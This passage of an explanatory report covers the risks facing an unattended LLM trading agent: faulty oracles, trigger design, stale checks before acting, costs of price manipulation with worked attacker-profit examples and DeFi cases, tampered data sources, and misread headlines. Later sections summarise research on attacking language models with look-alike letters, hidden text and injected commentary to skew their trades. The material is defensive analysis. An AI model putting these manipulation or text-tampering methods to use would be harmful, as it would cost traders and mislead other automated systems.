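A much smaller error caused more liquidations at Aave, a larger lending service, on 10 March 2026. Its oracle capped the price of wstETH, a similar token, using a stored exchange rate and the date to which that rate applied. An automated "risk agent" set the date to seven days earlier, but the rate could rise only gradually, so the two did not match and the cap fell below the true market rate. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) puts the error at 2.85% and the resulting liquidations at about $26.6 million. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations*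 (2026) counts 34 affected accounts. Such a small error could trigger these liquidations because the borrowers were already close to their limits.

An agent could have caught Moonwell's error by pausing whenever a price had fallen by more than half since the last reading. It should then check a second source rather than reject the price permanently, because tokens sometimes do lose half their value in minutes. The same test would have missed Aave's error, because a 2.85% fall in a day is ordinary for a crypto token. The agent could have caught that error only by comparing the reported price with the market price of wstETH.

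### Designing the trigger

An owner also has to choose between a trigger that fires when the price falls past a level and one that fires whenever the price is below it. If the agent starts up when the token is already at $1.50, a crossing trigger at $1.60 does nothing until the price has risen above $1.60 and fallen again, while a below-the-level trigger sells at once. The below-the-level trigger is usually better for a protective sale, because the price can cross the level while the agent is offline. But the agent then needs a record of past sales to avoid selling again, since the condition remains true at every later check while the price stays below the level.

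Some instructions are meant to fire repeatedly, such as buying $100 of a token each time it falls below $1.60. If the price hovers between $1.59 and $1.61, the agent could buy dozens of times in an afternoon. A separate reset level prevents this by keeping the trigger off after each purchase until the price rises above, say, $1.70.

A minimum duration makes the agent wait until the condition has held for a minute or so. This filters out freak trades but delays the sale in a real crash. The agent also needs a maximum age for the data. Berkshire's false price of $185 stood for over an hour and a half because no new trade replaced it, so it would have satisfied any shorter minimum duration. An agent that ignored trades more than a minute old would have stopped using the price almost immediately.

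Averages also need enough recent data. US exchanges limit how far a share can move from a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the last five minutes. When Berkshire reopened, that average covered only a few seconds of trades. Galik complains that it could follow the price almost move for move, even though the rules keep each reference price in place for at least 30 seconds. An agent that has just restarted has the same problem with its own averages.

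Ignoring the first minutes of the trading day may also help. In January 2023, NYSE staff left a backup system running after maintenance, and some shares began trading without the auction that normally sets their opening price. According to an SEC order, this led to trading pauses in 84 securities and thousands of cancelled trades.

Some false triggers come from arithmetic. In a two-for-one split, a company replaces each $100 share with two $50 shares. The owner has lost nothing, but a trigger at $80 fires unless the software adjusts it. Blockchain programs store amounts as whole numbers and record the number of decimal places separately, so a program that assumes six decimals when the token has eight misreads the amount by a factor of 100. A program that ignores time zones can accept old prices even if it limits the age of its data. At 14:00 in New York in summer, a price stamped 14:00 in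 universal time looks current but is four hours old. "Down 5% since yesterday's close" also needs a time zone for a token, because crypto markets never close.

The invented prices below show how much these choices matter for the 3,000 tokens in the $20,000 account. The naive trigger fires whenever the last trade is below $1.60. The careful trigger fires only once, after the midpoint has stayed below $1.60 for 60 seconds, with quotes no more than ten seconds old and a bid-ask spread of no more than 3%.

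| Time | Last trade | Bid / ask | Midpoint | Naive trigger | Careful trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | $1.66 | $1.65 / $1.67 | $1.66 | – | – |
| 10:00:30 | $1.21 | $1.64 / $1.66 | $1.65 | Fires | – |
| 10:01:00 | $1.65 | $1.40 / $1.70 | $1.55 | – | Ignores: gap of 19% |
| 10:01:30 | $1.63 | $1.62 / $1.64 | $1.63 | – | – |
| 10:02:00 | $1.59 | $1.58 / $1.60 | $1.59 | Fires | Starts timing |
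| 10:02:30 | $1.61 | $1.60 / $1.62 | $1.61 | – | Stops timing |
| 10:03:00 | $1.58 | $1.57 / $1.59 | $1.58 | Fires | Starts timing |
| 10:03:30 | $1.55 | $1.54 / $1.56 | $1.55 | Fires | 30 seconds |
| 10:04:00 | $1.53 | $1.52 / $1.54 | $1.53 | Fires | Fires |

The naive trigger fires five times, the first time because of one freak trade at $1.21. If the bids are large enough, the agent sells all the tokens at $1.64 and receives $4,920. With the careful trigger, it sells at $1.52 and receives $4,560. The naive trigger brings in $360 more only because the price happened to fall afterwards. If the token had gone back to $2.00, selling at $1.64 would have cost the owner $1,080. Under the decision rule for unattended actions, selling at 10:00:30 would make sense only if the chance of a lasting fall exceeded 1,080/1,440, or 75%, and a single odd trade is much too weak as evidence to support that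 estimate.

### From the check to the order

Even when a trigger fires correctly, the price can change before the trade. If a share closes at $101 and bad news overnight makes it open at $88, a stop order at $100 sells near $88. FINRA says such risks led major exchanges, including NYSE and Nasdaq, to stop accepting stop orders, though many brokers still offer them.

An LLM agent adds its own delay, because it reads a price and then spends some seconds deciding before it acts. The price can change in the meantime, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) found that 56 of 66 office, travel and banking tasks contained a step that relied on an earlier, possibly outdated reading. Combining the check and the action into one tool, with no model reasoning between them, cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

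Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents that operate websites. In one test, agents were told to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price on the page rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding. All ten agents failed this test and others in which a share price, a bid or the number of items in stock changed. The researchers tried two remedies on one agent. A warning in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. A program that checked the page for changes just before each click prevented every failure, and cut the time in which a change could go unnoticed from about ten seconds to 0.13 seconds.

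*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey published in July 2026, found only two papers on the problem, *Atomicity for Agents* and *Mind the Gap*.

Stopping after any change is a poor fit for trading, because a live price page changes constantly. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared guards on a database where another program made a change, sometimes harmless and sometimes not, just before the agent's action took effect. A guard that stopped the action after any change to the database blocked all of the harmless cases, and one that checked only the relevant record for changes blocked 80%. A guard that retested the original condition in the same operation as the action blocked none of them and let no unsafe action through. Testing the condition in a separate step just beforehand was no better than not testing it, as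 both were unsafe in 45.5% of trials. The researchers deliberately timed the changes to fall between the test and the action, so this figure is a worst case and not an estimate of how often the problem happens. The guard that retested the condition in the same operation also missed all five hazards that its condition didn't cover.

A limit order provides that guard in a market, because the exchange compares the price with the limit at the moment of the trade. This solves the $600 ticket problem, where the condition is a maximum price, but only half of the token problem. A limit of $1.50 prevents the agent from selling too cheaply, but if the price has recovered to $1.75 by the time the order arrives, the order will still sell tokens that the owner wanted to keep above $1.60. So ordinary code, not the model, should read the price again immediately before sending the order.

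How long a decision stays valid depends on how close the price is to the trigger. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) estimates this time by dividing the distance to the threshold by the average size of recent movements. If a token is at $1.52 and has been moving by about a cent every ten seconds, a decision to sell below $1.60 stays valid for roughly 80 seconds. At $1.59, it stays valid for ten. In five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were right when given had become wrong eight steps later. Rejecting approvals that had passed their estimated time limit reduced this to between 0% and 1.8%. None of the five systems was a market, and the method assumes that volatility will stay about the same, which is not true when news makes a price jump.

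The agent also has to know whether its order went through. Suppose it sends an order to sell the 100 shares and the connection drops before the broker replies. If the agent tries again and both orders succeed, an account with permission to borrow shares ends up short 100 shares. When Zheng and colleagues removed the test for whether an action had already taken effect, about 4% of simulated decisions became unsafe for most models. To prevent a duplicate sale, the agent can save an order number before the first attempt and use it for every retry, provided that the broker rejects repeated numbers. If the broker doesn't, the agent has to check its open and completed orders before trying again.

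## Making a price or data condition costly to manipulate

A minimum duration and a limit on the bid-ask spread protect a price trigger against accidents. They offer less protection against someone who knows the rule and can hold the token's price below $1.60 for 61 seconds. A trigger is safe only while making it fire costs more than anyone would gain from it. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi, 2026) applies this rule to programs that take their prices from exchanges on a blockchain. The cost of distorting the price for as long as the trigger requires should be far greater than the most anyone could gain.

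### How a manipulator profits from a trigger

Many tokens trade on automated exchanges, which are programs that hold reserves of tokens and dollars (or a dollar substitute) and trade with anyone. In a common design, the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars must stay the same after every trade. The price is the number of dollars divided by the number of tokens.

Suppose an exchange holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000,000, so the price is $1,000. An agent has instructions to sell 100 tokens when the price falls to $800. A manipulator who owns some tokens can profit from this in three steps:

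1. The manipulator sells 118 tokens and receives about $105,600. The exchange now holds 1,118 tokens and $894,400, and the price is $800.
2. The agent's trigger fires. It sells 100 tokens on the same exchange and receives about $73,400, or $734 each.
3. The manipulator buys back 118 tokens for about $88,100, and is left with the original tokens and a profit of about $17,500 before fees.

The manipulator's profit comes entirely from the agent. Without the manipulation, the agent would have received $90,900 for its 100 tokens, $17,500 more than it did. Fees of 0.3% per trade would cost the manipulator only about $600. They would protect an agent that sold three tokens, but not one that sold 100.

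The manipulator's main risk is that somebody else buys the cheap tokens first. Arbitrageurs are traders who buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is dear, and many of them use automated programs. If they restore the price to $1,000 before the agent reacts, the manipulator has sold tokens worth $118,000 for $105,600, a loss of about $12,500. Müller and colleagues give the general formula for this loss, where D is the number of dollars in the exchange and r is the factor by which the price moves:

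loss = D × (√r + 1/√r − 2)

Moving the price from $1,000 to $800, a factor of 1.25, loses the manipulator about 1.25% of D, the dollars in the exchange. The loss is proportional to D, so an exchange with ten times the reserves costs ten times as much to manipulate.

A manipulator who buys first can also keep buying until the price is back at $1,000, which raises the profit to about $26,600. The decision rule for unattended actions also applies to the manipulator. With this profit as the gain and the $12,500 as the loss, the attack is profitable on average if the chance of buying before everyone else is above 32%. For the 3,000 tokens in the $20,000 account, which the agent sells if the price falls from $2.00 to $1.60, the required chance depends on where the tokens trade. On an exchange that holds $50,000, the manipulator risks about $620 to gain $1,670 and needs a 27% chance of success.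 On one that holds $1,000,000, the manipulator risks $12,500 to gain $1,230 and needs a 91% chance. The owner can therefore leave the same instruction unattended with much less risk on the larger exchange, unless many other people's agents would also sell at $1.60.

### Averages, medians and minimum depth

The owner can make the trigger use a time-weighted average instead of the latest price. This takes little computation on a blockchain. *Ormer* (2024) explains that the program only has to save a running total of past prices, and it finds the average by subtracting an old total from the current one and dividing by the time between them.

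The cheapest way for a manipulator to lower a 30-minute average from $1,000 to $800 is to keep the price at $800 for the whole 30 minutes. If the blockchain processes a batch of trades, called a block, every 12 seconds and arbitrageurs restore the price after each block, the manipulator has to push the price down 150 times and loses about $1.9 million. But if nobody else trades on the exchange, a single sale of 118 tokens keeps the price at $800 for half an hour at no further cost. An average therefore gives the least protection on exchanges with little trading, even though the owner needs it most there. *ACon²* (2022) cites research showing that a manipulator can also reduce the cost by colluding with miners, who choose which trades go into a block and could keep the arbitrageurs out.

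If the price really drops from $1,000 to $700 and stays there, a 30-minute average takes 20 minutes to reach $800. The agent then sells at about $700. If the price keeps falling, the agent sells for less.

Another option is to take the median price from several exchanges. With three exchanges that each hold $1,000,000, the manipulator has to move two of them, so the loss doubles to about $24,900. Moving the simple average of the three prices to $800 would cost more, about $37,400, because the cheapest way is to push all three down together. Müller and colleagues find that averages are harder to manipulate than medians when the distortion is small, but can be much easier when it is large. Once a price has passed three times its starting level, each further increase costs less than the one before, so a manipulator can raise the average by pushing one exchange's price very high. They also calculate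 that if arbitrage between the exchanges is instant and free, the cost of manipulation depends only on the total reserves, whether the median or the average is used.

A median price can be cheaper to manipulate when small exchanges count as much as large ones. Suppose one exchange holds $1,000,000 and two others hold $50,000 each. If the three prices count equally, a manipulator can move the median by moving the prices on the two small exchanges, at a loss of only $1,250. If each price is weighted by the size of the exchange's reserves, the manipulator has to move the price on the large exchange, which costs $12,500. Müller and colleagues prove that these weights maximize the cost of the cheapest attack on a median.

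The median usually adds little delay, because the trigger can fire as soon as the second exchange follows the first. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) recommends taking a median from several price providers, but warns that serious distortions can follow if the market moves and the quoted price does not. An owner who uses a median therefore still needs to set a maximum age for each price.

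A minimum depth is the simplest of these protections. The agent ignores any exchange whose reserves are below a set amount. A minimum of $10 million, for example, would raise the manipulator's loss to about $125,000. This check adds no delay while the exchange is large enough. However, the people who supply the reserves can withdraw them, and many may do so in a crash. If that takes the reserves below the minimum, the trigger won't fire when the owner most wants to sell.

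| What the trigger uses | Manipulator's loss if arbitrageurs respond | Delay after a real fall to $700 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest price on one $1 million exchange | $12,500 | None |
| 30-minute average on that exchange | $1.9 million | 20 minutes |
| Median of three $1 million exchanges | $24,900 | Until a second exchange follows |
| Latest price on an exchange with at least $10 million | $125,000 | None, but it never fires if reserves fall below the minimum |

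The owner only needs a protection that costs a manipulator far more than the trade is worth. For the 3,000 tokens on the $50,000 exchange, a five-minute average raises the manipulator's loss from about $620 to $15,600, as long as arbitrageurs keep responding. If the token really fell from $2.00 to $1.20, the average would take two and a half minutes to reach $1.60. That delay is reasonable for protecting a sale that a manipulator could otherwise exploit for $1,670.

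### Attacks on lending services

Attackers have often used this kind of manipulation against lending services on blockchains. These services let anyone borrow against collateral, and an oracle's price determines how much. In December 2020, an attacker took about $7.8 million from one such service, Warp Finance. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) attributes the loss to two design choices. Warp used the current price from a single exchange without averaging, and it ignored how much that exchange held.

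The attacker did not need any money to start with, because of flash loans. A flash loan is taken out and repaid within a single blockchain transaction, and the whole transaction is cancelled if the borrower cannot repay. An attacker can therefore borrow a large sum, distort the price, exploit the program that relies on it and repay the loan before any arbitrageur can act. Because the attacker risks so little, market depth alone offers little protection.

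*Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* suggests a minimum delay between transactions as a defence, since it gives arbitrageurs time to intervene. An LLM agent that runs outside the blockchain already has such a delay because it cannot respond in the middle of another user's transaction, so a flash loan is of little use against it. The agent loses this protection if its owner moves the trigger into a program on the blockchain to make it faster.

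Timing also mattered in a February 2022 attack that earned the attacker about $3.8 million. According to *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, anyone could trigger a price update in the oracle, Twindex. The attacker distorted the market and then triggered an update in the same block. An agent that checks a price at exactly nine every morning has a milder version of this weakness, because a manipulator knows when to distort the price. Checking at random times, or averaging several checks, makes the attack more expensive.

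The best-documented case is Mango Markets, an exchange and lending service that lost $114 million on 11 October 2022. The account below comes from the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023), which the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, filed against the trader Avraham Eisenberg. It is one side's version, though Eisenberg's defence was that the trades were legal.

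Mango's oracle averaged the prices of MNGO, Mango's own token, on three other exchanges. Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts with $5 million in each. He used one to bet $19 million that MNGO would rise and the other to take the opposite side of the same bet, so he could lose no more than the $5 million in the second account. He then bought MNGO on all three exchanges within half an hour. On one of them, he paid just over $75,000 for about a million tokens, roughly eight times the usual hourly volume, and the price rose from $0.04 to $0.45. The price reached $0.13 and $0.91 on the other two.

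The price of Mango's token, MNGO, rose from $0.04 to $0.54, making Eisenberg's winning bet worth more than $200 million on paper. He used it as collateral to borrow nearly everything Mango had available to lend. When he stopped buying, MNGO fell to about $0.02, and the collateral became almost worthless. He later returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million, according to the CFTC (2023).

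Mango already took prices from several exchanges, and taking the median would not have protected it. The median of $0.13, $0.45 and $0.91 is $0.45, still 11 times the true price. All three markets for MNGO were thin, so moving two of them was not much harder than moving one. A 30-minute average would not have been enough either, because if the price rose steadily for half an hour, the average at the peak would have been about $0.29. A 24-hour average would have stayed below $0.05, but it would have taken half a day to reflect half of any real change.

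The more practical remedy was to reduce the attacker's potential gain. Mango let one customer borrow $114 million against a bet on MNGO, a token whose price anyone could raise tenfold on one exchange for $75,000. Limiting loans against MNGO to, say, $1 million would have made the attack a bad risk for someone who stood to lose up to $5 million. An agent's owner can similarly reduce the gain from manipulation by having the agent sell less on each trigger.

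The courts are not a reliable way to recover the money. A jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in 2024, but the judge overturned all three verdicts the following year. He set aside the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong venue, according to the law firm WeirFoulds. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud partly because Mango's program measured the collateral itself, so Eisenberg had made no false statement to it. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that prosecutors challenged the acquittal in a brief filed that December. They argued that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide set out what borrowers owed.

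### Weather stations, war maps and reporters

An agent can also act on a temperature, a map or a published report. These have no reserves to trade against, so how hard they are to manipulate depends on how hard it is to reach a sensor, an editor or a reporter. Manipulators often profit through prediction markets, websites where people bet on future events. Each bet names the source that will settle it, which gives everyone who has bet a reason to influence that source.

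On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the official thermometer at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport recorded sudden, brief rises in temperature. An anonymous user of Polymarket, a large prediction market, won $21,398 by betting that the high on 15 April would be 22°C, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The total bet on each day was more than twice the usual amount, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The French weather service, Météo-France, told DL News that it had examined the instrument and its data and filed a complaint about tampering. Police were still investigating when Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) listed a lucky coincidence as one possible explanation.

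Whatever the cause, comparing the airport's reading with other thermometers would have exposed the error, because it rose higher than anywhere else in Paris. The median of several stations would hardly have moved. A rule against sudden jumps would also have helped, since air temperature seldom rises and falls so quickly in the evening. Neither check would delay a bet on the day's high by more than a few minutes.

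The incident also shows that making smaller trades does not always protect an agent. Suppose an agent buys electricity whenever that thermometer reaches 22°C, because its owner expects people to turn on their air conditioning. It would have bought on 15 April even if nobody knew it existed. Its owner could not have reduced the incentive to tamper by trading less, because that incentive came from other people's bets. Before relying on a source, an owner should therefore find out whether anyone else has money at stake on it, and how much.

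The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US think tank, publishes a map of the front line in Ukraine that Polymarket uses to settle bets. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that in November 2025 someone edited the map to show a Russian advance on the city of Myrnohrad that had not happened, just as a bet on the city's capture was being settled. Polymarket paid the winners, and the edit was gone by the next morning, according to Responsible Statecraft. ISW (2025) confirmed that the edit was unauthorised and apologised, but did not mention betting. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that whoever made the edit had a stake in the bet.

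Polymarket's rules for similar bets made such an edit unusually valuable. Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by August 31* copies the rules of an earlier bet on Myrnohrad, which counted any red shading on a particular road junction as capture, even if control was later lost. A single error on the map was therefore enough to decide the bet. Struct's *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by November 30* shows that another bet named a second map, DeepStateMap, but allowed its use only if ISW's was unavailable. The second map therefore gave no protection when ISW's map was online but wrong.

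Waiting 24 hours to see whether the shading remained, or requiring both maps to agree, would have made the false edit useless. A day's delay does little harm when the question is who controls a city, but it would hurt an agent that trades on the news much more. That agent would need the second map to confirm the advance immediately.

People can also pressure whoever writes the source. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the Times of Israel's military correspondent, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. Polymarket users had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and the rules excluded missiles Israel had intercepted. Those who had bet "no" therefore needed his report to describe falling debris instead of a missile.

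In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) writes that strangers first sent him polite requests for a correction. Somebody then circulated a fake screenshot in which he appeared to agree to one, and an acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist a share of the winnings to persuade Fabian. Finally, a man who said Fabian was about to cost him and others $900,000 threatened Fabian's life and described where his family lived. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that The Washington Post reviewed one of these messages. Fabian refused to change the report and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

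Fabian puts the amount bet on that day at more than $14 million, while Calcalist's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* gives $23 million for the bet. Even the lower figure is far more than most people would need to bribe or frighten a reporter. Fabian worries that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings.

An agent that requires several articles to agree gains little if they all rely on the same reporter. One person who wrote to Fabian complained that an Indian business website was already quoting his report. For the Beit Shemesh strike, better corroboration would come from the rescue services, the army and video of the explosion. A bettor would have to corrupt or fake more than one of these to trigger the agent, but the agent would have to wait for the slowest of them.

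## Reading a headline correctly

An agent can sell the wrong shares because of an accurate report if it mistakes an old article for a new one, or a story about one company for a story about another. Someone can also alter the text so that a program reads something different from what a person sees. Even when an agent reads a report correctly, it needs evidence from outside the text to establish that the report is true.

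Suppose the $20,000 account holds shares in Harlow Foods, whose chief executive is Ann Reyes. The invented items below could all mislead an agent that matches words without working out what they mean.

| Error | Text in the feed | The actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Old news taken as new | "Police arrest Harlow Foods chief" (undated) | Police arrested a previous chief executive six years ago |
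| Wrong company | "Police arrest chief of Harlow Shipping" | The two companies have no connection |
| Missed negation | "Police deny arresting Harlow Foods chief" | There was no arrest |
| Missed condition | "Reyes faces arrest if she skips Friday's hearing" | There has been no arrest so far |
| Quotation taken as fact | "'They've arrested her,' claims former employee" | One person has made an unconfirmed claim |
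| Test data taken as live | "TEST Harlow Foods chief arrested TEST" | A news agency is testing its system |
| Wrong unit | Token price: 147 | The price is 147 cents, not $147 |

The wrong unit prevents a sale the owner wanted, because $1.47 is below the token's $1.60 trigger. The other errors cause unwanted sales.

### Old news and test data

On the evening of Saturday 6 September 2008, a link to an old article about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy appeared on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. The airline had long since emerged from bankruptcy. Google's news crawler had visited the site at 10:17 p.m. Pacific time. By 10:36 the link had appeared in a list of popular business stories, and the crawler followed it, according to Google's own account, *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008). The Register (2008) reported that the article had no date, so Google gave it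 the current one. The newspaper's owner blamed Google for taking the article from the archive, but the Sun-Sentinel soon admitted that it had mistakenly republished the story without its original date, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

On Monday, a reporter at a small research firm searched the web for "bankruptcy 2008", as he or she routinely did, and found the article. The firm's publisher told the Los Angeles Times (2008) that the reporter had thought it was new because of the date, and because the page also carried an item about Hurricane Ike. The reporter then posted a headline to Bloomberg's terminals: "United Airlines files for Ch. 11 to cut costs." (Chapter 11 is the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company keep operating.)

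Shares in United's parent company fell from more than $12 to about $3 in less than an hour before trading halted. They recovered after the airline denied the story and closed at $10.92, down 11.2% on the day, according to a press report copied in the blog post *Spooked investors flee United Airlines* (2008). About 15 million shares changed hands during the fall, Out-Law News (2008) reported. The Los Angeles Times says the Bloomberg headline appeared at about 11 a.m. Pacific time, but Elfenbein (2008), in *United Shares Plummet on Six-Year Old Story*, says United had denied the report by late morning in New York. The newspaper probably meant 11 a.m. Eastern.

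The reporter did check the date, but it was when Google had found the article, not when the Chicago Tribune had first published it. An agent that gets its headlines from a web search can make the same mistake. It needs to find out when the text first appeared anywhere, for instance by searching an archive for earlier copies. Some news vendors sell a novelty score for this purpose. Thomson Reuters has offered one alongside a score for tone, according to *News-based trading strategies* (2018). A novelty score could have caught the United story only if it compared the article with news from six years earlier.

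Some shareholders who never saw the headline probably lost money too. Marketplace (2008) pointed out that the plunge could have triggered automatic stop orders. A stop order at $10 might have sold 100 shares for as little as $300, though the same shares were worth $1,092 at the close.

Test data caused a less expensive error on 10 October 2017. Talking Biz News reported that Dow Jones Newswires published material from a technology test between 9:34 and 9:36 a.m. in New York, a few minutes after the stock market opened. The material included a story that Google was buying Apple for $9 billion, when Apple was worth more than $800 billion. According to the story, Google's employees responded with "Yay", and Steve Jobs, who died in 2011, had agreed to the deal in 2010.

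It is unclear how much the market reacted. According to PYMNTS, Apple's shares rose briefly to $158 before settling around $156. The rise was only a little over 1%, and City A.M.'s *Dow Jones newswire reports false story on Google buying Apple* describes the shares as mostly unmoved. PYMNTS and Gizmodo both suggested that trading algorithms were responsible for the rise, but neither offered evidence about who had been buying.

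An agent that trusts only established news agencies would have accepted the Apple story, since it came from one. Comparing the offer with Apple's market value would have worked better. A takeover normally costs more than the company's market value, so an offer of about 1% of that value should stop the agent from trading.

### The wrong company

News services often return articles that mention a company without being about it. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) describes a search for Microsoft that returned a headline about a 13% jump in Nvidia's shares. The article mentioned Microsoft only in passing, reporting that its shares had fallen by 1%. An agent that assumed every result was about Microsoft would have counted the headline as good news for Microsoft.

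The effect of such errors on prices is hard to measure, because a price that moves after an article may be responding to the news itself or to a program's reading of it. *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) separated the two effects with data from RavenPack, whose software scores articles on the Dow Jones Newswire within about 0.3 seconds. The software gives each company in an article a sentiment score and a relevance score from 0 to 100. A bank that only advises on a takeover typically gets a relevance score of about 20. RavenPack recommends that subscribers use only articles with a relevance score of 90 or more.

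RavenPack launched this service in April 2009. It later improved how its software identified companies and ran the new version on its old articles. The researchers could therefore find articles that the original software had scored as highly relevant to a company but the improved software had not. For these articles, subscribers' trading programs had received false signals that a person could have recognised by reading the text.

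In the first few seconds, prices moved about as far as after articles that really were relevant. The move began to reverse after about 30 seconds, roughly the time a fast human trader needs to read an article and respond. After two minutes, most of it had reversed.

The researchers also looked at articles from before the launch that the original software would have misclassified in the same way. No trader had received scores for these, so any reaction to them must have come from the news itself. The reaction in the first five seconds was significantly stronger after the launch, which is good evidence that the false signals moved prices. The evidence for a full reversal is weaker. The estimated reversal was about as large as the initial move, but it was not statistically significant, perhaps because few articles were misclassified.

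The opposite error, a low score for a relevant article, slowed the market's reaction, and the share of the two-minute price move that came in the first five seconds was 1.3 percentage points smaller. Traders also responded more strongly to RavenPack's scores in industries where the scores had recently been accurate, so an error there would presumably do more damage.

In a later version of the study, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2018) call the price distortions small. For a retail agent, timing is a bigger concern than size. If the agent takes a minute to misread the same article, it will sell after faster programs have pushed the price down, while the price is recovering.

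### How often language models misreport the news

RavenPack's early software made its mistakes before LLMs could read whole articles, but newer systems make mistakes too. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news.

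AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing. EBU (2025) noted in its press release that the assistants had improved somewhat since an earlier BBC study.

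The 20% figure can't be used to estimate how often a trading agent will misread a headline, because the assistants had to find their own sources and write a full answer, while the agent answers a narrow question about a text it is given. Today's models may also do better than those of 2025. The sourcing errors are more worrying for an owner who wants corroboration. The EBU toolkit that accompanies the study lists incorrect attribution of syndicated articles, which are copies of one outlet's report published by others. An agent that makes this mistake could count one report as two independent ones.

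Rizvani and colleagues tested ten models on a task much closer to the agent's: matching real headlines to the right company. Accuracy on unaltered headlines ranged from 89% to 97%. The researchers also report that a manual check of about 7,000 matches found no errors, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. One possible explanation is that the models sometimes gave no match instead of a wrong one, as happened with one of nine Nvidia headlines in a worked example. For an agent instructed to sell, failing to match a headline is usually safer than matching it to the wrong company.

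### Text that people and programs read differently

The main experiment by Rizvani and colleagues tested the effect of tampering with headlines in ways that a human reader can't see. They built a trading program that bought and sold ten large US stocks, starting with $1 million of simulated money. Each day it combined a price forecast with a one-week average of the sentiment scores that the language model FinBERT gave to each day's headlines, and it traded the next morning. Over 14 months from February 2024, it earned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for a version without the news.

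The researchers then altered the headlines about one company on one day, left everything else unchanged, and ran the 14 months again. They repeated this for every company and every day with news. One alteration replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic letters that look identical. FinBERT could no longer match 99% of these headlines to the company, so those headlines were left out of the sentiment score. The other alteration added a few words of bad news that a web browser doesn't display. This reversed the sentiment of 66% of the headlines.

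The largest loss came from altering headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024. Either alteration cut the return by 17.7 percentage points, from 19.2% to about 1.5%. The paper's abstract describes this as a reduction in annual returns, but the experiment measured the total return over 14 months. The average loss was much smaller, at 3.7 points for the look-alike letters and 3.2 for the hidden words. Tampering sometimes increased the return. For example, changing the letters in Nvidia's headlines on 29 February added 4.6 points.

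These results may be due as much to the trading program as to the attack. The look-alike letters did little except remove one company's headlines for one day, so an ordinary fault at the news supplier should have had nearly the same effect. If losing so little data changes the program's 14-month return by several points, the program is fragile even when no one attacks it.

The researchers also tried other language models, none of them newer than 2025. The table shows some of the results.

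| Model | Matched the right company, untouched text | Matched the right company, look-alike letters | Sentiment reversed by hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| O3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43.0% |
| O3 Pro | 95.0% | 46.4% | 86.4% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.3% | 12.1% | 86.0% |
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 65.6% |

OpenAI's O3 often recognised the Cyrillic letters and read the name correctly. The more expensive O3 Pro did much worse, so an owner can't assume that a better model will be less likely to misread a headline like this. O3 was also more confident, on average, when the headlines contained hidden words, so an agent that acts only when the model is confident would not be protected from this kind of tampering.

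A small, ordinary program that changed the Cyrillic letters back to Latin ones did better. It defeated the attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. But it works only for the substitutions on its list. An attacker could instead write "Goog|e" with a vertical bar, and changing every bar to an "l" would damage honest headlines that use bars as separators.

Many agents get no such cleaning by default. Rizvani and colleagues found that only one of four popular tools for collecting text from web pages, newspaper3k, removed hidden text, and that none converted look-alike letters. They also surveyed 27 people who work in financial technology. A third considered it very realistic that manipulated news could lead an AI system into a wrong trade, and over half considered it somewhat realistic. The sample was small, the researchers chose whom to contact, and the survey measured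 opinion rather than how often such attacks happen.

### Formatting and commentary

The way a feed presents its numbers can change a model's decision, even without hidden text. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) simulated markets in which two or three competing firms each used a language model to set prices. They altered what one firm's model read by, for example, writing a competitor's price as "147 cents" instead of "1.47", listing the firms in a different order, or adding a sentence such as "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand." Actual demand never changed, and the model already had the figures that determined it.

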